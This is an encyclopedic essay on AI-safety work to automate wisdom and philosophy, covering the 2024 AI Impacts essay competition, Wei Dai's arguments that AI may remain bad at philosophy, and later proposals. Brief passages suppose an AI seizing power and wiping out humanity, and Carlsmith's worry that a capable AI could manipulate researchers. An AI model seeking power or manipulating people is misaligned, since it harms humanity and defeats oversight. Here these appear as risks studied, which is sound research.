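# Efforts in the AI safety community to automate wisdom and philosophy

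## The 2024 competition and the case for automating wisdom

The automation of wisdom and philosophy is a small topic within AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. People who work on it ask whether AI systems can learn to think well about large, unfamiliar questions, and whether they will do so soon enough to help. Many of them come from AI safety or from effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They worry that AI could become clever long before it becomes wise. The topic had drawn little attention before 2024, when AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, ran an essay competition on it with $25,000 in prizes.

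### What the terms mean

In the announcement that opened the contest, *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt defined wisdom roughly as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". He described a smart but unwise plan as one made of clever steps, each following well from the one before, in which the planner loses sight of the original goal and the last steps work against it. Suppose some hospital managers want healthier patients. They treat short waiting times as the sign of good care, find that a lack of beds causes the waiting, and free up beds by sending people home early, so the patients end up sicker.

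Wisdom in this sense also includes noticing when the categories people have been using (what philosophers call an "ontology") rest on a bad assumption. It is narrower than the everyday idea of wisdom, since it does not include kindness, long experience, or judgment about which goals are worth having.

The competition defined philosophy as trying to find answers by thinking when nobody can observe them. A chemist can mix two compounds to see whether they react, but there is no comparable test for whether a computer program could suffer. David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan and one of the judges, made a similar distinction in a comment in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. He pointed out that physicists are still doing physics when they argue about whether strings are among the basic components of the world, and that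 philosophy of physics starts where evidence could not settle the matter even in principle. Taken literally, the competition's definition would also include much of pure mathematics, although proofs give other people something to check.

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress and what makes philosophical reasoning good. Anyone who wants to train a machine to do philosophy has to deal with it, because training requires some way to tell good output from bad. Among other questions, Cotton-Barratt asked entrants what a "science of philosophy" would look like, in which experimenters give a model new questions, withhold the true answers and see which methods do best. Such experiments require somebody to know the true answers already. Cotton-Barratt was also unsure whether automating wisdom and automating philosophy are one topic or two.

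### Four dangers

Cotton-Barratt hoped that progress in the area would help with four dangers. One is that people sometimes do predictably unwise things that they later regret, and when the stakes are high enough, the damage may be irreparable. His example was the development of AI, which will put people in situations so new that experience offers little guidance. Wise automated advice that they had reason to trust might help them make fewer such mistakes.

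People also act on philosophical views that may be wrong, and he pointed to AI consciousness and AI rights as examples. A society might mistreat machines on an enormous scale if it wrongly believed they couldn't feel, or give up a great deal for machines with no inner life if it wrongly believed they could.

AI systems could make both kinds of mistake themselves. Cotton-Barratt asked readers to imagine a system that wipes out humanity to secure its own power and later, on reflection, wishes it hadn't, a mistake that a wiser system might have avoided. And if superintelligent systems end up running much of the world, their conclusions about philosophical questions that now seem remote will matter. His example was acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation between agents who can neither communicate with nor affect one another. Each works out what the other would do and keeps its side of a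 bargain they could never discuss. Acausal trade may or may not make sense, and a powerful AI could make a very large error by engaging in it when it doesn't or refusing it when it does. Better understanding might lead to AI that handles such questions competently. Failing that, he suggested, it might help people agree on which parts of their thinking they should not hand over to AI.

He declined to say which of the four worried him most because he thought the area was too little explored for him to be confident in his guesses.

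One reader objected to the extinction example, commenting that wisdom could just as easily have the opposite effect. The reader thought that wisdom and human-centred ethics were separate, and that a wiser system with bad goals would be more dangerous. Cotton-Barratt called this a fair point. He replied that wisdom might not straightforwardly increase safety, and invited entries on when it does and doesn't.

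The objection seems strong, because the competition's definition of wisdom requires so little. An AI that sets out to seize power and avoids every large-scale error counts as wise under that definition. The extinction example works only for an AI that acts out of haste or confusion, against its own considered values. More wisdom would make that AI safer but a power-seeking one more dangerous, so how much it helps depends on which kind developers are likely to build. This is the ordinary problem of AI alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its makers intended), and wisdom in this sense doesn't solve it. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the two dangers that involve human mistakes, because the goals there belong to people.

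### Why wisdom might fall behind, and whether to speed it up

The case for acting early starts from the premise that people's choices determine the world's course, and that people choose better when they have better thinking to draw on. Advanced AI will present them with many new, high-stakes decisions. For a while, the quality of those decisions will depend on how much careful human thought has gone into them. Cotton-Barratt argued that at some point it will probably depend on how good, reliable and widespread automated thinking about new situations has become. He wrote that at any given level of general ability, a system's capacity for wisdom or philosophy may or may not have kept up.

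He offered this as a possibility and did not explain what would hold wisdom back. Part of an explanation appears in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which Cotton-Barratt co-wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AI improves fastest on tasks with plenty of good data and a clear way to score the results, as when the program AlphaGo learned by playing against itself. Companies also build the most profitable applications first. Large-scale errors are rare and may take years to come to light, and errors in philosophy never come to light that way. If Forethought is right about what drives progress, AI should improve at wisdom and philosophy late.

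The organisers' response to this draws on an older idea, differential technological development. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, because a ban will fail somewhere, and for some technologies a single failure is fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others, such as vaccines and antiviral drugs ahead of biological weapons. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, gave the more familiar example of low-emission energy, which governments bring forward to limit climate change. They added that the approach is useful only where someone can foresee a technology's effects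 and change its timing, and found that both are sometimes possible.

Bostrom listed intelligence enhancement among the technologies worth promoting, but admitted in a note that it would also make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions. A wise adviser would also help such people pursue their ambitions.

Many people in AI safety are wary of "capabilities work", meaning research that makes AI more powerful, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. Cotton-Barratt considered whether automating wisdom counts as capabilities work and answered "Maybe!" He conceded that wisdom is certainly a type of capability, and that a high level of it probably needs general abilities well beyond those of 2024. But he argued that it matters how fast AI gains wisdom relative to other abilities. He feared a world in which machines can automate smart actions but not yet wise ones, and work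 aimed specifically at wisdom could narrow that gap.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives a fuller answer. Some applications, such as tools for automated negotiation, are far from core AI research. They might speed AI up a little by adding to hype and investment, and slow it a little by drawing talent from other AI work, and the net effect is probably very small. Other applications could spill over into general AI progress. For those, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against what the world would have gained from the extra time that slower AI progress would allow. Forethought sees getting an application sooner as the main benefit of a push to develop it. The push might bring it forward by only weeks or months, or by years if the market neglects it, but even a short lead could mean that a protective capability arrives before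 the dangerous one it counters. Forethought acknowledges that the lead may also vanish if market forces catch up or if later AI makes the same work trivially easy.

Where automated philosophy falls on this scale depends a good deal on the project. The charge seems to apply to one competition entry, in which Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel proposed training language models in "cross-context deduction", roughly the ability to draw a conclusion from premises encountered in separate places, arguing that philosophy needs it. Linh Chi Nguyen, a judge who works on how AI systems make decisions, enjoyed the paper but guessed that success would do net harm, because the advance in dangerous capabilities would outweigh the gain to philosophy. Forethought suggests collecting known errors in decision-making to help build better advisers, which looks less risky, though it too might make a model better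 at reasoning in general.

### How the competition ran

Cotton-Barratt announced the competition on 16 April 2024, and entrants had until 14 July. They could write in any format and at any length, although he mainly had in mind essays of 500 to 5,000 words. They could use AI if they disclosed it. The suggested questions fell into four groups: automating wisdom, automating philosophy, "thinking ahead" (which parts of the research people could automate in time, and which would need humans) and "ecosystems" (who should do the work, and what would justify trusting an AI's advice).

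The panel was to have five members. Besides Manley and Nguyen, it included Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs Elicit, a company that builds AI for scientific reasoning, and Bradford Saad, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute who studies the risk that AI agents cause catastrophes through philosophical error. The fifth, Wei Dai, has written since 2010 about what philosophy is and whether AI will be good at it, but withdrew from the formal judging because of timing problems.

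The competition received 90 entries, and the organisers thought only one was obviously just the work of a language model. AI Impacts announced the winners on 28 October, fifteen weeks after the deadline. It had planned to award a first prize of $10,000, a second of $5,000, four category prizes of $2,000 and four runner-up prizes of $500. But the judges agreed more about which four entries were best than about their order, and many entries fit more than one category. AI Impacts therefore divided $20,000 among the top four according to the judges' average views, and spent the remaining $5,000 on ten runner-up prizes of $500.

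Rudolf Laine won $7,000 for essays on how much of wisdom comes from stored experience rather than fresh calculation. Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for trying to define philosophy and wisdom precisely enough to automate them. Chris Leong won $4,000 for essays on how to train wise AI, and Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for asking whether people should simply build more datasets of wisdom-related skills. Delaney (2024), a runner-up, disputed the contest's premise in *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, preferring machines whose careful reasoning people can check.

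### What the judges made of the field

AI Impacts chose to publish the judges' criticisms along with their praise. Nguyen and Saad both urged people to read Ruthenis's second-placed essay with a strong critical eye. Nguyen also had reservations about highly conceptual work like the top two entries, because it has a long way to go before it affects anything.

Stuhlmüller's reaction to the entries was "Wow, this area really needs a lot of work". He thought that work on the subject should ideally improve the concepts people use, follow good epistemic practice with sound reasoning, and connect to experiments, observations or working systems. He estimated that the essays achieved between one and one and a half of these three on average. That is one judge's impression, and he published no scores to support it. He did not think the subject was hopeless, because different essays had different strengths,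 which suggests that each of the three is possible in this subject. He thought anyone could take one of the essays and develop it where it was weak. He also noticed that some of the questions in the announcement, especially under "thinking ahead" and "ecosystems", were not directly addressed by any essay.

Saad recorded how reading the entries changed his views. He had expected big theoretical insights about automating philosophy to be extremely hard to come by, and the entries made him more confident of that. He had been mildly optimistic about narrower insights and practical projects, and became more so. His view of automating wisdom changed most. He had been somewhat sceptical that it was a fruitful line of research, but came away thinking that there was more useful theory to be done than he'd expected and that the subject deserved at least somewhat more work than the very little it was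 getting.

He would leave the foundational questions to AI researchers and senior philosophers such as David Chalmers, Alan Hájek and Timothy Williamson, working together. He suggested smaller projects for everyone else, such as building datasets and tests of philosophical reasoning, or finding toy cases in which an existing model makes the kind of philosophical mistake that could be catastrophic in a more powerful one.

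## Wei Dai's argument that AI may stay bad at philosophy

By the time of the competition, Wei Dai had spent fourteen years on the question of what might hold AI back at philosophy, which the organisers left mostly open. He is a computer engineer who made his name in cryptography, and he has published his views mainly as short posts, with long comment threads, on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) wrote that he moved from science to the philosophy of science as a teenager. That led him to probability theory, then to decision theory (the study of how to choose well), and at about 35 to metaphilosophy, because decision theory seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy. He guessed that at each step, 90 to 99% of the people who had come that far went no further.

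Assembled from his posts, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI systems, or the people using them, will act on answers to philosophical questions, and some wrong answers would do enormous and permanent damage.
2. A mind can be highly intelligent and still unable to do philosophy, so greater general ability does not guarantee philosophical competence (reasoning well enough about such questions to avoid disastrous errors).
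3. Developers train AI on good examples and on people's judgments of its output. In philosophy good examples are scarce, and people often can't tell good work from bad.
4. Developers could instead write down what good philosophical reasoning consists of, but nobody understands it well enough, and finding out may take decades.
5. Meanwhile AI will keep speeding up technology, and very few people are working on the problem.

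Conclusion: there is a serious risk that AI will guide irreversible decisions while it is still bad at philosophy.

Dai thinks AI might fail at philosophy, and that nobody has a good reason to be confident that it won't.

### Why intelligence might not be enough

Dai began his argument in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010). He wrote that to build an AI that was safe for humanity, people would have to solve either metaphilosophy or most of the open problems in philosophy, and would have only decades to do it. He wasn't optimistic about either, but metaphilosophy seemed slightly easier to him, or at least people had put less effort into it.

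Wei Dai was puzzled that humans can do philosophy at all. His example was the theory of probability and decision. People started with no concept of probability. They learned to calculate what a gamble is worth on average, then found rules for revising beliefs as evidence comes in (Bayesian updating), and then a "universal prior", which gives a starting probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express. More recently they have found reasons to think that even these ideas are wrong or incomplete. It is hard to see how this ability would have helped foragers or early farmers survive.

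A machine might not be able to do philosophy. Dai imagined an agent that starts from the universal prior, updates perfectly and always takes the action with the best expected result. Such an agent could be highly intelligent, but if the prior is wrong it will never detect the error, because it can't question the rules it runs on. He offered three explanations of why humans are different. Perhaps nearly every kind of mind can do philosophy and this agent is an exception. Perhaps evolution produced the ability by accident while selecting for something else, or perhaps humans were just lucky. He didn't know how to tell which was right. The answer matters because if nearly every mind can do philosophy, AI developers will get the ability without having to work on it.

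The example shows only that such a mind is possible. Language models are not much like it, since they learn from human writing, in which plenty of people question their own assumptions. Dai needed a separate reason to think machine learning would miss something, and he gave one in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019).

Dai suggested there that philosophy is what people do with questions that confuse them and that they have no established method for answering. It may work on any problem, but it is very slow, so people have mostly used it to find faster methods, such as the scientific method. A proof settles an argument in mathematics, but there may be no number of rounds of argument and counterargument that is sure to settle a philosophical one. Dai compared philosophy to a theoretical computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its answer at any time.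 The computer counts as solving a problem if it eventually stops revising and the answer is right, but an observer can never be sure that it has stopped.

Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and the experience changes how they do both in future. A model trained to imitate this process might learn to evaluate arguments fairly well. But there are too few examples for it to learn how people come up with good new ideas, and the changes in philosophers' heads leave no record to learn from. Developers might therefore copy only the evaluation and have a computer search for the arguments the model rates highest. Dai thought this might work out well, but he couldn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts would not lead to disaster, especially in the long run.

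One commenter proposed gaining that confidence by building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and checking them against one another and against human reasoning that the models had not seen. If the models kept agreeing, people could act on answers that most of the models rated acceptable. Dai thought this much riskier than properly understanding philosophy, because every model might fail on a class of problems that nobody had discovered and so nobody would test. This seems right, but human philosophers might fail on those problems too.

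### The black-box and white-box routes

Dai had already described the possible ways to build an AI philosopher in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). Developers could solve all the philosophical problems themselves and program in the answers, but they would have to foresee every one the AI might face until the end of the universe. That leaves two approaches in which the AI does the philosophy.

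On the black-box route, the AI uses the minds of human philosophers to answer its philosophical questions, for instance by running detailed simulations of their brains, and its builders never learn what those philosophers are doing. That makes the process hard to test or debug. Dai also worried that an AI would need superhuman abilities to get enough computing power for the simulations, so it would become extremely powerful before it had any philosophical answers to guide it. Nobody could safely test it beforehand, and it might cause a disaster in the meantime.

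A commenter replied that the box contains only people, whom researchers could test in the usual ways once they could simulate brains. Researchers could also test the AI separately, on simpler boxes they fully understood. Dai answered that cruder AI modelled on the brain would probably arrive before faithful simulations, so a plan that waited for the simulations would come too late.

In the white-box approach, people work out what philosophy is in enough detail to write it as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising approach. So few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence it was beyond human ability, but he also saw no progress and no clear hints about how to proceed. He concluded that people probably couldn't solve these problems with high confidence until they became significantly smarter, and he suggested working on increasing human intelligence first, for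 example through embryo selection.

A language model trained on philosophical writing is closest to the black-box route, except that it has only what philosophers have published and can't consult them.

### The comparison with AI-drawn hands

In January 2024, Dai made the point with a more everyday example. Image generators could then produce beautiful landscapes but gave people six fingers or two thumbs. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai (2024) listed the likely reasons for these errors and the reasons to expect a fix, and asked which of them also applied to philosophy.

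| Factor | Hands, early 2024 | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples to learn from | Scarce, since other objects often hide part of the hand | Scarce |
| Unhelpful examples | Many tiny, blurred hands | Much poor material under the label "philosophy" |
| Share of all training data | Small | Small |
| Making more good examples | Easy: take more photographs | Slow and difficult |
| Explicit understanding | Good: anatomy holds no deep mysteries | Poor |
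| Judging the result | Easy: anyone can spot a sixth finger | Difficult |

Philosophy has all the disadvantages in the top half of the table and none of the advantages in the bottom half. One commenter pointed out that "scarce" can describe two different situations. Good examples may exist and only need to be collected, as with drawings and photographs of hands. Or, as may be true of philosophy, people may not agree on what counts as good, so there may be nothing to collect. Dai said he was unsure which situation applies to philosophy and gave some weight to each.

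The AI safety researcher John Wentworth doubted that image generators were especially bad at drawing hands. He suspected that their landscapes were just as bad, and that people notice mistakes in hands because they are so sensitive to them. Others disputed this, pointing out that the same generators drew faces fairly well. But if Wentworth was right, the lesson for philosophy is worse than the one Dai drew, because bad philosophy, like those landscapes, could look fine to nearly everyone.

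As the comparison would lead one to expect, AI-drawn hands have since become much better, which Dai noted in a later comment. He added that the leading models of early 2025 still couldn't count fingers. When shown a picture with eight fingers, three of them answered ten and ChatGPT answered twelve. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the test is little evidence about AI now. The improvement in hands doesn't count against Dai, who had said that hands were "ultimately not a very hard problem", but it doesn't support his view of philosophy either, since nobody doubted that people could recognise a good hand.

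### Objections and Dai's replies

The simplest objection is that AI will learn philosophy by default, from the existing literature and from people rating its answers. When a commenter raised this under the hands post, Dai replied that he was "pretty uncertain", and that so much uncertainty left a lot of room for risk. He had given a firmer reason in the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, where he wrote that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise the good kind. His example was Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take an open box holding a thousand dollars. Many professional philosophers would take both boxes, and Dai thinks they are wrong. His example depends on his being right about a question that divides experts, but even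 if he is wrong, some careful thinkers are misjudging it, and a company collecting ratings couldn't tell which ones.

Ratings would also depend on the raters' philosophical training. On the EA Forum copy of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a commenter with a philosophy degree imagined a chatbot explaining truth in terms of evidence and logic. Analytic philosophers, who prize explicit argument, would find the answer sensible, while a committed phenomenologist (a philosopher who starts from the structure of experience) would say it wasn't philosophy at all. An answer in the style of Jacques Derrida would get the opposite reactions, so whoever selects the training data has to favor one tradition.

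The commenter under the hands post also argued that people would notice if AI was bad at philosophy and wouldn't give it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths. Dai answered this argument in the EA Forum discussion, where he wrote that AI was then so bad at philosophy that almost nobody trusted it. He feared that it would come to seem better without improving enough, and that people would then be hard to dissuade from relying on it. The comparison with maths supports his concern, since other people can check a proof more easily than a philosophical argument.

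Some people now hope to rely on such systems. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a working prototype called Pensatura, which Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building to supply philosophical judgment fast enough to inform important decisions. Dai's 2024 complaint that more people were visibly working on AI's hands than on its philosophy seems outdated given projects like this one.

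The same commenter asked why Dai singled out philosophy instead of working on the general problem. Training on human ratings rewards whatever looks good to the raters, which could just as easily produce bad economic policies that look good. Dai replied that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy. He thought philosophical incompetence would make attempts to align superhuman AI fail. It would also leave people without the wisdom to handle new technology, so that religious or political groups might, for example, lock in their present values for ever to show loyalty. And people would have no defence against AI that had become expert at bad but persuasive arguments. This explains why the stakes are higher in philosophy, but not why philosophy needs its own solution, because a general method for rewarding truth over appearance would help there too. Dai's stronger argument is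 that economic policies eventually have visible results, so a method that works for them might still fail for philosophy.

Connor Leahy, who was then building an AI company, made a more basic objection in 2023. He wrote that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, so good philosophy needs feedback from the world, just as physicists build particle accelerators to understand the fundamentals. He expected to clear up more of his own philosophical confusion by running a company than by thinking hard in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and who had ever succeeded that way. Leahy replied that acting in the world had taught him a lot about practical decisions and his own values, which is believable but doesn't quite answer Dai. Running a company can correct someone's views about people and institutions, but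 it's hard to see how it could show whether a computer program can suffer. If Leahy is right that reasoning goes astray without feedback, both humans and AI will do worst on questions of that kind, which is close to what Dai fears.

Leahy also suspected that there is no correct metaphilosophy to find, just as there are no "right" preferences, and that people are making it up as they go along. Dai agreed that this was "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it. Another commenter thought this possibility would make the work more urgent, because AI can't discover the right way to do philosophy if there isn't one, and people would need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing philosophy over to AI.

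In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai argued that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, he said, AI probably won't help much with it, at least compared with how much it speeds up technology. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that technology already moves faster than philosophy, and that the important question is whether AI would widen the gap. He thought AI might narrow the gap, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave more room for improvement. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong, but Dai said nothing in the exchange that rules them out.

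### Why so few people work on it

Few people in AI safety have acted on Dai's argument, which is odd if the argument is good. In 2023 Dai described the positions of four people he knew, without naming them because most of what he knew came from private conversations. One expected the first human-level AI to gain a big lead and, if it was aligned, to quickly make digital copies of human minds and leave the philosophy to them, which is a form of the black-box route. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent and felt fairly sure it would work, but was too busy to write it up. The third kept metaphilosophy in mind while working mostly on other parts of AI safety. The fourth thought the problem was important and neglected, but was better suited to working on intent alignment, which means getting AI to try to do what its users want. Dai thought this was far from "humanity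 has got this handled". Four acquaintances are too few to represent the field, but only one of them claimed to have a solution, and nobody else could check it.

Dai later saw this neglect as part of a wider pattern. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he called a problem illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot for decision-makers. He argued that making such problems legible matters more than working directly on any safety problem, because solving legible problems tends to bring powerful AI sooner, and solutions to illegible ones are unlikely to be used in the systems companies deploy.

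That November, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he listed more than twenty problems he had tried to explain over the years. They included the need for philosophically competent AI, both to help with safety research and to avoid catastrophic mistakes afterwards. He felt some hopelessness about getting the problems across to the right people. He wrote that future AI advisers might understand them, but would have to be good at philosophy because many of the problems are philosophical. Much of the case for targeted work on wise AI depends on whether anyone can improve AI's philosophy faster than its general ability. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post wondered whether this was possible, since philosophy depends on central skills such as reasoning precisely and noticing confusion.

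Dai is less confident than most others in this group that anyone can build wise AI soon. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives reasons to think AI could do philosophy well, but doesn't promise that it will. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, treats the task as one part of a mature science of AI alignment. Dai wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI-powered manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy. Judging from comparable fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics, he thought this might take at least several decades, and he doubted that people could deal with all such risks without a long pause in AI development. In 2019 he told another commenter that there was a significant chance that solving philosophy well enough for a pretty good future would turn out not to be so hard, but he didn't want to rely on that.

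### The Long Self-Correction

In June 2026 Fin Moorhouse interviewed Dai for Forethought's podcast. They discussed whether the wisdom of the leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, maths and science, and how the pursuit of status distorts people's moral decisions. The following month Dai turned to the failings of the people building AI.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argued that humans are too flawed to build or oversee powerful AI safely, or even to serve as the model for its values. They have no workable moral theory and are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, yet they trust their own judgment in both. He cited the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX as a case of people trying to do enormous good while overrating their own competence. He wrote that status drives much of human morality and that flattery or a plausible argument can easily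 lead people astray, so an AI that faithfully did what people wanted would still not be safe. He proposed that humanity spend a long period trying to fix these flaws before it builds superintelligence, and warned that this effort might fail.

Dai's main reason for hope was that people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on such things over a very long time. He had raised this puzzle in his 2010 post and still had no explanation for it. One commenter thought there was no mystery, because machines had made decent behaviour easier and publicity had made it more rewarding, while people's underlying values had hardly changed. If so, there is less reason to expect the progress to continue.

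The philosopher Toby Ord replied that he agreed with much of this. He endorsed both Dai's idea and his own proposal, the long reflection, as "parts of the same thing". The long reflection is a period in which humanity would work out its values before taking irreversible steps, and Ord saw Dai's list as showing what people would have to fix during it. He too had meant the period to come before superintelligence, and thought it should ideally last thousands of years. But he wasn't fully convinced, and said he wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful claim.

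They still disagreed about what should come first. Ord wanted humanity to make itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, and then to reflect. Dai thought humanity couldn't be safe until the correction was largely finished, because flawed people might steer the process to a wrong conclusion or end it early out of overconfidence. Ord expected such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and pointed to three thousand years of progress without a formal plan. That record is weak evidence for his view, because for nearly all of that time nobody could make a philosophical mistake permanent.

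## Proposals for AI that does philosophy well

Several people have proposed ways to make AI better at philosophy despite the difficulties Dai describes. Their proposals all face the same obstacle, which is that nobody can check most philosophical answers. When developers train a model on mathematics, they can have a computer check its answers and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct ones. In philosophy they usually have no correct answer to compare with, so it isn't clear which reasoning to reinforce.

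Answers in other subjects can also be hard to check, but usually less so than in philosophy. As Carlsmith points out, nobody in 2025 could easily test a prediction about AI in 2027, but people could grade older or shorter-term forecasts and learn something about which methods work. People never get that kind of feedback in philosophy, especially in ethics. They can find out what philosophers agree on, but the philosophers may all be wrong.

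### Defining philosophy precisely

Thane Ruthenis, who came second in the 2024 competition, thought the main obstacle was the lack of a precise definition of philosophy. On this view, a good definition would let people judge whether an attempt at philosophy had succeeded, and eventually automate the work.

Ruthenis defined philosophy as deriving new ontologies, meaning sets of concepts that divide some part of the world into pieces people can study separately. Chemists, for instance, study molecules and reactions, and they can do so without knowing any psychology. To make this exact, Ruthenis borrowed a condition from John Wentworth's work on abstraction. Let L₁, L₂, … Lₙ be detailed facts about some part of the world, and let H be a proposed higher-level description of it. H is a good description if, at least approximately, for every i:

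P(Lᵢ | H, all the other L's) = P(Lᵢ | H)

In words, once you know H, the other details tell you nothing more about Lᵢ.

Suppose that half the children on a hospital ward have measles. Of those with measles, 90% have a fever and 90% have a rash. Of the others, 10% have a fever and 10% have a rash. Within each group, the two symptoms are unrelated. If you don't know whether a child has measles, learning that she has a fever raises the probability of a rash from 50% to 82%. If you know that she has measles, the probability is 90% with or without the fever. Whether a child has measles accounts for the whole connection between the symptoms, so it passes the test.

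David Manley, one of the judges, wasn't sure how the condition applies to a concept such as "tree". A tree can have exactly 10,000 leaves or exactly 10,001, but not both. If the L's are these exact states, learning that one holds reduces the probability of every other to zero, so "tree" fails the condition even though it is a good concept.

Ruthenis could reply that the number of leaves is one variable with many values, and that the L's should be separate things, such as several trees. But then somebody has to choose the right variables before applying the test, and Ruthenis admitted that how to choose them was an open question.

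The more serious weakness is that the condition only tests concepts that somebody has already proposed. Ruthenis suspected that people find new concepts by trying many possibilities partly at random, guided by rules of thumb that nobody has identified. The search also needs many concrete examples, which are hard to find for questions like which machines can suffer.

The judges' comments, which AI Impacts published with the results, were mixed. Manley and Bradford Saad thought the definition captured only part of what philosophers do. Manley also wanted to know how the condition relates to explanatory and predictive power, which philosophers of science usually look for in a theory. Linh Chi Nguyen found that many of the conclusions didn't follow from the preceding arguments.

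Manley was more positive about the essay's account of wisdom, which Ruthenis defined as having good rules of thumb about one's other rules of thumb. On this account, a wise person can predict how a particular way of planning will turn out in the real world. Manley thought this helped explain why something built from a lot of past data, such as the early language model GPT-1, can still not be wise.

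### Training smaller skills

In an essay for the same competition, Gabriel Recchia suggested building datasets for skills that help people avoid large mistakes, such as detecting errors, noticing when small errors have added up, breaking a task into parts and spotting misleading statements. This proposal did not require a definition of philosophy. Developers could train models on the datasets, or put examples in a prompt to bring out abilities a model already has. The datasets would cover several subjects so researchers could see whether a skill learned in one carries over to others.

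People could start on this with little money and no access to unreleased models, and Saad noted that philosophers could already help. Nguyen liked the proposal's simplicity, but complained that it didn't address whether more data would improve wisdom. She also thought it gave too little detail about what the datasets should contain. In the final version, Recchia added more ideas and a link to a project that was building such datasets.

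Whoever builds a dataset of errors has to know where the errors are. Philosophers can often agree that an argument is invalid or that a word changes meaning halfway through, but they agree much less about whether the argument's premises are true. A model trained on the agreed cases should get better at catching invalid reasoning and shifts in meaning, which would be useful, but an argument can have neither flaw and still reach a false conclusion. When a model reports no errors, people also cannot easily tell whether it has missed one.

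### Whether the ability will come by default

None of this special training would be necessary if AI became good at philosophy by becoming good at everything else. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, gives one reason to expect that. Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, believes that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. He thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. It advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some of them mediocre, and doesn't depend on a few visionaries.

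If Williamson is right, an AI that can use the methods of the other sciences should be able to use most of the methods of philosophy. Developers could also run many copies of it at once, each working on a small part of a problem. The post still rates Dai's view as more likely to be right, though without much confidence.

One commenter pointed out that people have imperfect but useful formal theories of scientific and mathematical reasoning and nothing close to them for philosophy, which is odd if philosophy is just another science. Another argued that mathematicians can agree on what a point or a line is and then do geometry, while philosophers have to keep questioning the categories they think with. Someone replied that concepts can mislead people in any science, so the difference may be only one of degree.

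Even if Williamson is right that philosophy is an ordinary science, it could still be one of the last that AI masters, because AI improves fastest where a computer can score the results.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, also expects AI to become good at philosophy eventually by default, because an AI that is better than humans at everything will, by definition, be better at philosophy. He calls this part of the problem "Capability". He thinks the main challenge is "Disposition", which is whether the AI will use that ability in the way people want.

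Philosophers often take a familiar concept and work out how it applies to an unfamiliar case. Carlsmith suspects that, at least in ethics, there may be no objectively correct way to do this. If so, an AI could be brilliant at a kind of philosophy whose conclusions people would reject. He therefore writes about "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection.

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Brainwashing obviously counts, but people are less sure about emotional rhetoric, and they have never dealt with anyone who can predict their reactions as well as an advanced AI might. Suppose an AI knows you will approve of its plan if it explains the plan one way and object if it explains it another. It can't avoid manipulating you by asking what you think, because the way it asks will decide your answer. It has to work out for itself, in a way you would endorse,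 what counts as manipulation. Carlsmith thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systematically manipulated humanity.

He doesn't think most philosophical mistakes are anywhere near that serious, or that people have to solve philosophy before they build advanced AI. His plan is to build AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, and then to use it to help with the harder philosophical work. Meanwhile developers could:

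- collect examples of excellent human reasoning, especially from people applying a principle to a real case they have just met
- let models reflect on their own principles in a safely contained setting, and study where that leads
- use tools that show what is going on inside a model to judge how it reasons, as well as what it concludes

He admits that the order of events is the weakest point. Any AI capable enough to help with this research may also be capable of manipulating the researchers, so developers need to have dealt with manipulation before they start.

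Dai commented under Carlsmith's essay that it didn't emphasise the difficulties enough. He asked what would happen if AI overtook people in most areas but lagged behind in philosophy, since by then it would seem too late to stop. Carlsmith's argument about capability doesn't rule this out, because it applies to an AI that is better than humans at everything. Carlsmith does accept that getting AI to be good at philosophy early may matter, and that developers may have to work to achieve it.

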